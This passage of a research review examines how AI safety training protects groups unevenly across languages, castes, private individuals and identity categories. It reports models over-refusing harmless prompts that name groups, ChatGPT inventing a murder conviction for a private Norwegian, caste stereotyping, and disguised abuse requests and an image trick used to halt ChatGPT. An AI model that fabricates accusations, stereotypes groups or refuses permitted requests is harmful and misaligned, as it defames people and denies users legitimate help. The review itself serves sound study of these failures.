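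The Pidgin results are clearer evidence of a safety gap, since comprehension fell much less. Llama 3.3 70B refused about as often in Pidgin as in English, but when it didn't refuse, 48% of its replies were harmful in Pidgin, compared with 26% in English. A test that measured only refusals would have missed this difference. The model had apparently learned to answer some harmful requests safely in English, for instance by correcting a false claim, and did this less often in Pidgin.

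A better measure would be the rate of harmful replies among the requests that a model understood. The published totals don't give this rate. For GPT-4o mini in Yoruba, it would be 57% (41/72) if every harmful reply followed a request the model understood. But Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 11% of the Yoruba requests and understood only 8%, so some of its harmful replies must have followed requests it didn't show it understood.

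Researchers could also check comprehension by asking a model to translate each harmful request into English in a separate conversation. If it translates the request correctly and also fulfils the original, poor comprehension can't explain why it complied. Testing harmless requests of similar difficulty in the same language would be a further check. The most direct test is to retrain the model with added safety examples in that language and check that its comprehension hasn't also improved.

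*LSR* (2026), a test for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that RLHF cut harmful output by about 45% in languages with plenty of training data but by only 20% in those with little. Models probably saw fewer safety examples in the low-data languages and also understood those languages less well. Comparing languages before and after ordinary safety training can't separate these two causes.

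Safety methods that rely on a model's internal activity may also work less well in less-used languages. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) measured how this activity differs between harmful and safe English requests, and how much of that difference appears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, less than 10% of it appeared in every case except Swahili in Llama, where about 27% did.

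Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models represent the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal, because literal translations and versions adapted to local culture produced very similar activity. However, the two versions are in the same language and share much of their wording, so they could produce similar activity even in a model that barely understands either. Without a comprehension test, the weak signal could reflect either a missing connection to refusal or poor understanding of the language.

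### When test samples are uneven

Small samples can make rare cases look safer or less safe than they are. M-ALERT has more than 1,200 requests attacking ethnic groups but only about 120 attacking disabled people, an estimate based on the steps between its reported percentages. One unsafe reply therefore changes the score for disabled people by 0.8 percentage points, compared with less than 0.1 for ethnic groups.

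Tests of moderation models, which flag harmful text rather than refuse requests, have the same weakness. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) rewrote hateful posts about 28 target groups as reasonable-sounding arguments. On average, 12 moderation systems and general language models detected 76.8% of the original posts but only 21.2% of the subtlest versions. Some of that drop is due to the rewritten posts, because human annotators accepted only 64% of a sample of the subtlest versions as valid examples of hidden hostility.

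Each group has between 20 and 300 base posts. If a system detects half of them, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points for a group with 20 posts and 6 points for a group with 300. Su and colleagues ranked the rewritten posts by how persuasive their arguments seemed and took the top 300 for each group, but groups with fewer than 300 kept their weaker posts too. Detection rates could therefore differ between a common group and a rare one because of the quality of the posts, even if the system treats both groups alike.

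## Two cases: caste and little-known people

Caste affects hundreds of millions of people but, unlike most of the groups in these tests, doesn't feature prominently in American debates about prejudice. Private individuals are rarer still in training data, where a person's name may appear only once or never.

Caste is a system of hereditary ranks that began in Hinduism, although many Indians of other religions also have a caste. It traditionally has four broad classes, with Brahmins (priests and scholars) at the top, and each class contains many smaller castes. Dalits, long treated as untouchable, rank below all four. Caste discrimination is illegal in India, but caste still affects whom people marry and what work they do, and a person's surname often reveals their caste. For affirmative action, the government recognises Scheduled Castes (mainly Dalits), Scheduled Tribes (tribal communities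 outside the caste system) and Other Backward Classes (disadvantaged castes in the middle). These groups make up roughly two-thirds of the population, and everyone else belongs to the General castes.

### Who appears in stories about India

Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) report in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* that more than 380 papers study gender and race in language models, while only a handful study caste. They had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. The plain prompt only asked for a story, while two others also showed the model its previous stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times for each event and state, then repeated the whole set with an instruction to mention the participants' caste where relevant. The caste results come from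 the second set and the religion results from the first.

With the plain prompt, General castes appeared far more often than their share of each state's population. In birth stories, the excess ranged from 34 percentage points in Odisha to 54 in Uttar Pradesh. In death stories, it ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. The population shares are uncertain because India's 2011 census counted Scheduled Castes and Tribes but not Other Backward Classes, but this is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

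Asking for more stories changed the mix of castes inconsistently. In birth stories from Rajasthan and Odisha, asking for "another" story pushed General castes below their share of the population. In Uttar Pradesh, General castes stayed 43 points above their share even when prompts asked for variety. The mix of religions changed much less. The plain prompt produced too many Hindu stories in all four states, and the other prompts reduced the excess only in Odisha, where the model switched mainly to tribal rituals and rarely to Muslim ones.

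The model varied caste more than religion, even though researchers have studied religion more. This may be because the caste prompts drew attention to caste by telling the model to mention it, while the religion prompts didn't mention religion. The difference therefore doesn't show that religious bias is harder to shift than caste bias.

Seth and colleagues suspect a winner-take-all effect, in which a group with a modest lead in the training text dominates the output almost completely. A lack of data is a poor explanation for the near-absence of Muslims from the stories, because they are about 14% of India's population and plenty of text discusses them. Preference training could produce a winner-take-all effect. If a base model made 80% of its wedding stories Hindu, a reward advantage as large as in the earlier RLHF example (Δ/β = 2) would in theory raise the share to 97%. Seth and colleagues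 couldn't test this or any other explanation because they had no access to the training data.

The more varied stories were not always better informed. In Odisha, the researchers couldn't find 18.2% of the caste names anywhere, compared with 2.4% in Uttar Pradesh, and the stories about tribal rituals typically didn't name a tribe. The model also wrote about marriages between caste groups much more often than they occur. The rate was close to what it would be if the bride's and groom's groups were chosen independently, which is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the groups, where *p* is a group's share of the population. For example, if three groups made up 30%, 45% and 25% of the population, about 65% of marriages would be between groups. The model seems to have attached caste labels to stock characters without accounting for how caste affects marriage.

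### Stereotypes about caste

Leaving a group out of stories is a milder harm than demeaning it. In October 2025, MIT Technology Review published an investigation that tested OpenAI's models for caste stereotypes and refusals. Asked to complete 105 sentences with either "Dalit" or "Brahmin", GPT-5 gave the stereotypical answer in 80 (76%). For example, it filled in "Dalit" for the sewage cleaner and "Brahmin" for the clever man. Random answers would match the stereotype about 50% of the time.

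The older GPT-4o refused to complete 42% of the sentences, while GPT-5 almost never refused. Text about caste presumably hadn't become scarcer between the two models, so a change in later training more likely explains the drop in refusals. The magazine also tested Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which depicted "a Dalit job" as dark-skinned men with brooms or in manholes. OpenAI didn't answer questions about the findings and pointed to published information about Sora.

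In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues compared caste with better-covered categories using Indian-BhED, a benchmark that pairs stereotypical sentences with opposite versions. Most of the models they tested, including GPT-3.5, favoured stereotypes about Indian castes and religions more strongly than stereotypes about gender and race. This fits the idea that developers have worked hardest on the categories that American researchers study. However, each category has its own sentences, so the models may favour the Indian stereotypes more strongly just because those stereotypes are more common in ordinary text.

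*FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, avoids this problem by putting different identities into the same scenario. It covers 24 castes, 12 religions, 30 regional groups and 19 tribes. In one task, a model is given two versions of an event, such as a man picking a tourist's pocket, with the man from a different group in each, and chooses the more plausible version. The researchers convert many such choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and call a model negatively biased against a group if it links the group more with bad events than with good ones. The 14 models they tested were consistently biased against marginalised groups such as Dalits. Asking the models to explain their choices didn't always reduce the bias.

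*How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), a small audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, found that more recent models still have some of these problems. Asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office, all three gave surnames associated with dominant castes. They also readily gave a name for a person doing manual scavenging, the outlawed but persistent practice of removing human waste by hand. Grok chose Ramesh Valmiki, a surname associated with a Dalit community long forced into this work. Claude chose Ramesh Kumar and Gemini chose Kabir Verma, which are much weaker evidence of bias.

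The audit also asked the models to polish professional biographies of people who described themselves as Dalit. Gemini deleted the word from two biographies and Claude from one. Grok usually kept it and did the most to preserve people's chosen identity, though it also gave the most openly casteist answer in the audit. The article reports individual answers without model versions or overall rates, so it can't show how often either problem occurs or whether the models have improved since 2025.

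Removing caste terms can make a model look less biased without making it fairer. In *AMBEDKAR*, Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues (2025) masked the names of castes and religions in Indian news passages and asked models to fill them in. They count a correct guess as bias, even though a passage about protests over job quotas may contain good clues to the group involved. Their remedy does not change the small model that writes the text. A second model checks the candidate tokens and favours those whose probability changes least when the researchers alter the context, for instance by replacing "violent" with "peaceful".

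This reduced the bias score by up to 26.41%. In one example, the small model had completed a sentence about discrimination in elections by making the speaker a Dalit candidate, and the corrected version made the speaker a teacher. That avoids a stereotype, but it also removes caste from a sentence about discrimination. Even this dataset has a long tail, with about 29,000 prompts for six religions and 17,000 for 136 castes, so the average religion has more than 30 times as many prompts as the average caste.

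### A false accusation against a private person

Whether a particular person has committed a crime is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews why models often guess at such facts. When a fact rarely appears in the training data, a model can often reduce its training loss by predicting whatever usually comes next in similar passages, so its answer may be false even though it is fluent and typical of those passages.

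A general rule such as "don't accuse people of crimes without good evidence" could still protect someone the model knows nothing about, because following it requires no facts about the person. Badhe and colleagues report that preference training can make models hedge on obscure questions or decline to answer them, but can also make them refuse harmless ones.

ChatGPT followed no such rule when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked it who he was. It told him that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was false, and nobody had ever accused him of a crime. In March 2025, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority (noyb, 2025). It cited the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which requires companies to keep personal data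 accurate.

The answer also correctly gave Holmen's home town, Trondheim, and his number of sons, and its age gap between two of the boys was close to the real one. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* notes that it is unclear where these details came from. The model could have guessed Trondheim, one of Norway's largest cities, but guessing the number of sons as well would be quite a coincidence. It may have been trained on a little text about Holmen and filled the gaps with a typical crime story. Many news articles that introduce an unknown person by full name are about crimes, which could make a crime story an easy guess.

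Holmen wrote to OpenAI and, according to the complaint, got a template reply. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model to give accurate answers about him, which would fix the problem for only one person. By then, a general change to the product had already stopped the accusation by making ChatGPT search the web when users asked who someone was. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT no longer called Holmen a murderer. OpenAI told the BBC, in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that the complaint concerned an older version without search.

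Web search can help people who have never complained, but it is not safety training. It depends on the search running and finding reliable pages, and noyb warns that the false information may still be in the model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has since taken over the case as lead authority, and noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

OpenAI had used a much narrower fix for some other people. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT ended the conversation with an error message whenever certain names came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter that checks the model's output before the user sees it. 404 Media's *Not Just ‘David Mayer’* reports that asking ChatGPT to read the name "David Mayer" spelled backwards also triggered the error, which fits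 a filter on output.

The table shows what journalists found out about the names, and includes Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation.

| Name | Known history | Blocked in early December 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery | Yes |
| Guido Scorza | Made a GDPR request to delete his data | Yes |
| Jonathan Turley | Wrote about a sexual harassment allegation that ChatGPT had invented, but didn't sue | Yes |
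| Jonathan Zittrain | No known complaint | Yes |
| David Faber | No known complaint | Yes |
| David Mayer | OpenAI said a tool had flagged the name by mistake | No longer |
| Mark Walters | Sued OpenAI | No |

Complaints explain only part of this list. Hood's case is the clearest, because OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements about him. Scorza's block also seems to have been a response to his deletion request, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. Turley had complained publicly, but said OpenAI never contacted him. Zittrain hadn't asked for a block and didn't know why he had one. Walters's name wasn't blocked, even though he had gone to court.

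A name filter is an extreme form of separate association that the developer writes by hand instead of training into the model. The filter on Hood's name did not protect Holmen. It also worked only in ChatGPT, so software that used the same models through OpenAI's programming interface could still output Hood's name.

The filter blocked every harmless use of the name, including references to other people who shared it. A teacher with a student called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Attackers could also use the filter to make ChatGPT stop responding. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint text inside an image of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image.

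### A general rule for privacy and patches for accuracy

OpenAI told Canadian regulators that it had also trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to refuse to give out private or sensitive information about anyone, even if the information was publicly available online. The regulators' findings show two limits of this protection (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, 2026). OpenAI's idea of sensitive information was narrower than the law's, which also covers rumours and opinions about a person. OpenAI had also never assessed how accurate its models were about individuals, although it had tested their accuracy on subjects such as maths and history.

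A rule against revealing private facts doesn't necessarily stop a model from making up a public scandal. The false answer about Holmen described a case that had supposedly shocked Norway, so a model could have treated it as true and already public.

OpenAI mostly relied on requests from the people affected to deal with false claims. If it could verify that the information concerned the requester, it decided case by case whether to act. When it couldn't correct the model, it added the person's details to a blocklist. OpenAI said it wasn't feasible to make a trained model forget specific information, so it handled deletion requests with the same blocklist and by filtering the details out of future training data. The regulators looked at OpenAI's newer safeguards but didn't assess any later models.

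Verification is hardest for people with common names or few identifying details online. In 2023, a person in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for all the personal data about them that it had used in training. OpenAI replied that it had no index of people in its training data, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025). It could search for an identifier such as an email address, but that would miss passages about the person that didn't include the identifier. A search for this person's email address found no match. OpenAI therefore can't reliably tell people how often they appear in its data, and testing whether little-known people get less protection would require that number.

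As of 2026, people still have to ask for protection individually. OpenAI asks them for proof of identity, links to the relevant chats and detailed reasons for removal, according to its help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. This process can help someone who has seen a false answer about themselves, but a private person may never learn that ChatGPT gave one to an employer or neighbour.

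This also makes complaints a poor guide to how common the problem is. Suppose 100,000 private people ask a chatbot about themselves. If it invents a serious accusation against one in 1,000, and one in 100 of those accused complains, there will be one complaint. There will also be one if it accuses one in 10,000 and one in ten complains. A single complaint could therefore mean 100 false accusations or 10, and neither figure includes accusations that only strangers saw. The Holmen case does show that the failure happened, and that a general change to the product stopped it when the model's training had not.

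It's also uncertain whether a lack of data caused these errors. Besides Holmen, ChatGPT invented accusations against Hood, a mayor, and Turley, a well-known law professor. Hood had exposed bribery, so the training text may well have linked his name to the crime, and the model could have confused him with the culprit. More text about the same scandal might not have fixed that. Researchers could test whether scarcity matters by asking an open model about people whose names appear a known number of times in its training data, and comparing how often it invents accusations. They could then retrain it with some of those mentions removed.

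## Experiments that leave a group or category out of training

Testing a finished model can't separate the effect of a group's safety examples from the effects of everything else that sets the group apart, such as the pretraining text about it. Retraining one model with and without the group's examples keeps the other factors fixed, so any change in protection larger than the random variation between training runs must come from the examples.

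A complete experiment compares three versions of the model: one from before safety training, one trained with the group's examples and one trained without them. The transfer ratio is the share of the gain in protection that remains when the group's examples are left out. Most of the experiments below lack one of the three versions or remove several groups at once.

### Native Americans as the missing group

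Brito and colleagues ran the clearest test of this kind on Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model from 2024. Each training pair matched one of the model's own abusive replies to a MiJaBench request with a refusal from Gemini. They left out every pair about Native Americans, trained the model with DPO, and then gave it about 2,000 disguised requests for abuse of Native Americans. Its defence rate on these requests was 32% before training and 73% after.

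With that many requests, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. If the model had learned a separate association for each group, the rate should have stayed near 32%, so this result rules out the strict form of that hypothesis for this model and this kind of request.

This result doesn't show how close the model came to a general rule, because Brito and colleagues don't report results for a model trained with the Native American pairs. But the defence rate can't exceed 100%, so the transfer ratio is at least (73 − 32)/(100 − 32), or 0.60. If including those pairs would have raised the rate to 85%, the ratio would be 0.77.

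Leaving out Native Americans was also a fairly easy test. Nine of the 13 groups in the English test are ethnic, national or religious, so eight broadly similar groups could remain in the training data. A harder test would remove both disability groups, because nothing else in the set closely resembles them. Disabled people had the lowest average protection across the 14 models Brito and colleagues tested, although for this model Chinese people had the lowest, at 27%.

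The researchers' method of building pairs would leave people with disabilities less protected even if the category had not been left out of training. Each pair required a refusal from Gemini, which refused only about 38% of the 2,000 requests about people with physical disabilities. At most 760 of these requests could therefore have produced a pair, compared with up to 1,140 for Black people. A developer who trains a model on a stronger model's refusals also passes on the stronger model's weaker protection of some groups.

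The trained model may also have learned to recognise the test's style, because the same Qwen model wrote all the requests, using the same four kinds of disguise and 21 kinds of setting for every group. Brito and colleagues partly addressed this by leaving a disguise out of training instead of a group. The requests they left out present a hateful claim as an established premise and ask for a logical analysis of it. The defence rate on those requests still rose from 6% to 39%, so the model had learned more than how to spot the other three disguises. But it complied with the remaining 61%, and these requests used the same settings and came from the same Qwen model as those in training.

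MiJaBench has no harmless requests in the same style, though these would have helped settle the question. Running neutral statements through the same rewriting process would be a fairly easy way to produce them. Brito and colleagues also didn't check how the training affected the model's other abilities.

Finally, Native Americans were missing only from this last round of training. Meta had already trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and the data for that training may well have included abuse of Native Americans. The experiment therefore shows that new examples about other groups can improve a group's protection, but it doesn't test what happens to a group absent from all safety data.

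### Removing identity terms from Anthropic's data

Chehbouni and colleagues came closer to the complete design, but they removed 50 identity terms at once. They chose three older models without extensive safety training: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They trained one copy of each model on only the helpful part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset, one on the full dataset, and one on the full dataset minus every prompt containing an identity term.

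They then tested each copy on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts that can look unsafe, and sampled 25 replies to each prompt. The table shows how often the models refused.

| Model | Safe prompts: helpful part only | Safe: full data | Safe: identity terms removed | Unsafe prompts: helpful part only | Unsafe: full data | Unsafe: identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
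| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

With the copies trained on helpful data as the "before" models, the transfer ratio for unsafe prompts is 0.80 for GPT-2, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.95 for OPT. Most of the refusals remained after the identity terms were removed. But this is weaker evidence about group abuse than it seems, because only some of XSTest's prompts concern discrimination. The filter also left in attacks that use slurs or coded language instead of one of the 50 terms, and slurs are among the most distinctive words in the red-teaming part of the dataset.

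Chehbouni and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so their count also includes replies in which a model apologised because it didn't understand. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the replies from GPT-2 trained on the full data, but in 0.1% of the replies from the copy trained on helpful data. The models probably learned to apologise from the many preferred replies in which Anthropic's early model had failed to answer.

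Removing the terms made GPT-2 and OPT refuse fewer safe prompts, as the researchers had expected, but Pythia refused slightly more. All three models also refused fewer unsafe prompts. The gap between a model's two refusal rates shows how well it tells unsafe prompts from safe ones. For GPT-2 the gap went from 27.5 to 26.0 percentage points, for OPT from 36.6 to 37.9, and for Pythia from 28.2 to 22.2. Deleting the examples mostly made the models less ready to refuse anything, without making them better at choosing what to refuse. (Chehbouni and colleagues say they never meant the filtered dataset as an improvement.)

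Removing the same number of randomly chosen pairs as a control would show how much of this is due to the identity terms. The filter removed only about 4% of the pairs, and differences as small as Pythia's could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

### How the same examples cause protection and over-refusal

To measure over-refusal by group, Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 50 XSTest prompts related to discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the safe prompts that contained "African American" and 88% of those with "Hispanic", but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". The same model refused only 61% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, so it refused safe prompts containing "African American" more often than unsafe prompts.

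The differences broadly follow the imbalance in the dataset, where "young" and "older" appear more often in ordinary requests for help than in attempts to provoke the model. When the researchers retrained GPT-2 without prompts that contained identity terms, it refused fewer safe prompts for almost every term. This is good evidence that those prompts had caused much of the over-refusal.

The same examples also provide protection, as in the linear model of refusal. A training pair in which a refusal is preferred to an insulting joke about African Americans can make the model more likely to refuse both when a message requests an insult and when it names the group. The first effect can protect other groups too, while the second blocks harmless messages about African Americans. Deleting such pairs, as in the filtered dataset, reduces over-refusal but also removes some protection. Adding harmless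 messages about the group can reduce over-refusal without removing protection.

An experiment that leaves a group out of training should therefore test harmless messages about both the missing group and the included groups, because this kind of over-refusal should mainly affect the included groups.

### Reducing one bias and testing another

Researchers have also left whole categories, such as religion or age, out of training meant to reduce bias, and have reached conflicting conclusions. These studies mostly measure whether a model favours stereotypes, not whether it refuses to write abuse, so they are more relevant to the fairness side of safety training.

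The most pessimistic come from Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*. They took ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, tried to reduce bias about gender, race, religion or profession, and then tested all four categories. Their test, StereoSet, gives a model a sentence such as one introducing a Hispanic neighbour, then compares the probabilities of three continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and something irrelevant. The overall score is

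*L* × min(*S*, 100 − *S*)/50

where *L* is the percentage of items on which the model prefers a relevant continuation to the irrelevant one, and *S* is the percentage on which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. A model with *L* = 90 and *S* = 60 scores 72. If *S* fell to 50, it would score 90.

The score for the targeted category improved significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 experiments. Scores for untargeted categories got significantly worse in 31.5% of the 480 tests. For instance, attempts to reduce bias about race lowered the average score for race by 1.70 points and the score for profession by 3.20.

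Chand and colleagues conclude that models store different biases in overlapping ways, so changing one disturbs the others. That may be right, but the methods often failed even in the category they targeted. Three of the four lowered *S* there in 35% to 45% of experiments, whereas an intervention with no real effect would do so about half the time by chance. One of these three adds an instruction to the prompt, and the other two subtract a "bias direction" from the model's internal activity while it runs.

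Only the fourth method, BiasEdit, changes the model's parameters, so it is the closest to training. It lowered *S* in the targeted category 72.5% of the time, but results varied widely across models. The 31.5% figure combines all four methods, so it mostly reflects interventions that leave the model's parameters unchanged. A drop in the overall score can also mean that the model became less coherent without becoming more prejudiced.

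Religion showed both the best and the worst side effects. Chand and colleagues attribute this partly to religion's close ties with other categories. However, the test has only 78 items about religion, so the margin of error on *S* is about ±11 points. Chand and colleagues acknowledge that small samples could have exaggerated the effects.

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) report much more encouraging results in *Debias It Yourself*. They wrote five procedures for a model to follow, each based on a technique psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model identifies a stereotype, explains why it is unfair and replaces it with a fairer statement. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B only on examples about gender, bias also fell in categories left out of training, by up to 14.8 percentage points.

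That figure comes from versions in which the model also revises its answer before giving it. The revision prompt includes a warning that the input may contain stereotypes and an instruction to remove any bias from the first answer. This instruction applies to religion or age as directly as to gender, so the prompt covered categories that were left out of training.

In the main experiments, which trained on all nine categories, training did little by itself. On a test that pairs stereotyped sentences with alternatives, training alone reduced Llama 3.1 8B's bias by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. Revision alone reduced it by 11.8 points, and the two together reduced it by 15.0. Across three models and six measures, training alone produced two clear improvements, one clear deterioration and 15 results too uncertain to count as either.

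The combined method of training plus revision could also avoid stereotypes by refusing or deflecting questions. In a small test of 50 open-ended prompts, it cut the average harm score from 0.96 to 0.10 on a scale of 0 to 6, but raised the score for refusing or deflecting from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2. Training alone cut the harm score only to 0.76 and left the refusal score unchanged.

### When the missing category is religion

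Training sometimes transfers without a revision prompt. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) trained models on Panda, a set of about 95,000 English sentences that people had rewritten to change the gender, race or age of the person described. They broke down the StereoSet results for Llama 3.1 8B by category and tested six languages.

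| Category | In the Panda data? | Where bias fell |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Yes | All six languages |
| Race | Yes | English, Korean, Turkish and, to some extent, Spanish |
| Profession | No | A similar pattern to gender |
| Religion | No | English and Spanish only |

Results for profession probably improved because many stereotypes about jobs are also about gender. Changing a female nurse to a male one in a sentence weakens both. Stereotypes about religion have less in common with anything in Panda. But results for race didn't improve in French or German even though race was in the data, so whether the data includes a category doesn't fully explain the results.

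Including religion in the training data didn't guarantee an improvement either. A DPO dataset that covers gender, race and religion barely changed any category on StereoSet. The dataset has only about 1,100 prompts, and Neplenbroek and colleagues think a larger version might have worked better.

On a separate question-answering test, Panda reduced mainly age and gender bias in English, but in Dutch, Spanish and Turkish it also reduced most other kinds. If the models had learned a general lesson about fairness, those other biases would probably have fallen in English, the training language, too. Panda also made the models much worse at answering questions and at replying in the right language, and a model that guesses at random shows no bias on this test. The researchers tried to prevent this problem by scoring only questions that the model could answer when ordinary first names replaced the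 groups, but that may not have fully worked.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also treated languages as missing categories. They used DPO to train models on about 25,000 English pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, then tested toxicity in 16 other languages. For Llama 3.1, the most toxic of 25 continuations scored 0.54 on average before training and 0.34 after, on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. Training models to imitate only the non-toxic text increased toxicity, so the contrast with toxic examples seems to have mattered.

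In the Llama and Gemma models, the benefit was larger in languages with more text in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, with correlations between 0.4 and 0.6 in absolute value. The two Aya models, which Cohere built for 23 languages, showed no such relationship. Protection therefore carried over to languages missing from this training, but in some models it carried over less where pretraining data was probably scarce.

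### Why some lessons transfer and others don't

The largest transfer comes from an experiment where the right answer was unusually simple. In *Breaking Bias, Building Bridges*, Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 13B questions such as whether to work with deaf students on a project. They counted "yes" as unbiased for friendly actions and "no" as unbiased for unfriendly ones, such as avoiding someone. They trained the model on six categories, including age, disability and gender, and tested it on seven others, including religion, race and nationality. Biased answers fell sharply in all seven, in one comparison from 35.8% to 1.7%.

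The group never affects the right answer to these questions, so a model can answer them all correctly from the verb alone. Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the model did something like this. After training on yes-or-no questions, it improved greatly when choosing between "likely" and "unlikely". But when choosing between "mostly" and "rarely" after a description of a good or bad experience with the group, it still gave biased answers about half the time. The improvement carried over to new groups much more reliably than to new ways of asking.

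The researchers also tested the model on BBQ, a multiple-choice test with a different format, using questions that gave too little information to justify singling anyone out. Accuracy rose from 36% to 43%, compared with about 33% for guessing among three options. Accuracy on nationality, which was missing from the training, rose by 10 points, while accuracy on age and disability, which were included, fell slightly. The model doesn't seem to have learned one category at a time. It may have learned a modest general lesson about fairness, or just changed how it answers multiple-choice questions.

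The studies trained models to do different things, which explains much of the disagreement between their results. Whatever the group, the right response is always to refuse in MiJaBench and always to accept the person in the questions about working with others. In such cases, learning theory predicts that one rule can cover groups missing from the data, and both experiments found strong transfer.

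StereoSet mostly tests particular associations. Knowing that a claim about Hispanic people and English is a stereotype doesn't help identify which claims about Sikhs are stereotypes. Training that weakens these associations one at a time should help a category left out of training only where its associations overlap with those in the training data, as they do for gender and profession. The mixed results for Panda fit this explanation.

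Different shortcuts also score well on different measures. A model can do well on MiJaBench by refusing everything, and on the questions about working with others by reading only the verb. On StereoSet, a model that picks at random between the stereotype and its opposite gets a perfect *S* of 50, though its overall score drops if it also loses coherence. So a crude shortcut would have looked most like a general rule in the experiments with the strongest transfer.

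All of these models except Qwen3.5-27B, in *Debias It Yourself*, are small or old by late-2026 standards. Outsiders can't run these experiments on the leading closed models because they can't remove a group from the developer's safety data. The developers could, and they could choose a group like Taoists, for which the data contains few similar groups and little text about the abuse they face.

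## What reward models and chat models represent internally

Behavioural tests often can't show whether a model learned a general rule or a separate association for each group, so researchers also look inside the models. Reward models are the easiest to inspect because they turn everything they learned from preference data into one score per reply.

### Low scores for the names of groups

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading open reward models on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

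One Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to "love" and similar words, while a Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model's 22 lowest-scoring tokens included "blacks", near "killers" and "massacres". The Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score, below "jihadists" and almost every code fragment.

Christian and colleagues suggest that preference data mentions minority groups disproportionately in unsafe or rejected replies, so a reward model learns to give the names of these groups low scores. Dixon and colleagues found the same kind of error in toxicity classifiers. Christian and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and developers document their preference data too poorly for outsiders to check.

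"Blacks" and "homosexuals" are often derogatory as nouns, so a low score might reflect how people use the word rather than whom it refers to. A second comparison, with rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, partly avoids this problem. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd among more than 7,000 items, while the ten reward models put it around 6,591st on average. "Human sexual activity" fell almost as far, from 45th to 5,913th. The visitors weren't a representative sample, but the models seem to give low scores to subjects that often come up in unsafe conversations.

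This looks more like avoidance than hostility. The researchers searched for the two-token answers that the Gemma-based model scored lowest, and "Jews" appeared in the results both for the question about the greatest thing ever and for the one about the worst. A model that had learned hostility toward Jewish people should have scored the word highly as an answer to the second question. Low scores on both suggest a penalty for mentioning the group at all, although each answer also contained a meaningless code fragment that may have lowered its score.

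A group that never appears in preference data should escape both this penalty and the over-refusal that hostile examples cause. But its name might still score badly because it is rare. All ten models tended to give common words higher scores as answers to "the best thing ever", and most did so for the other two questions. Part of the reason is that positive words are more common in English. After the researchers adjusted for this, the effect remained in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question.

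The preference for common words probably comes from pretraining, because developers build reward models from existing language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from either Llama or Gemma. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Closing it took roughly 100,000 pairs, which still didn't close the gap between Qwen-based models and the other two families.

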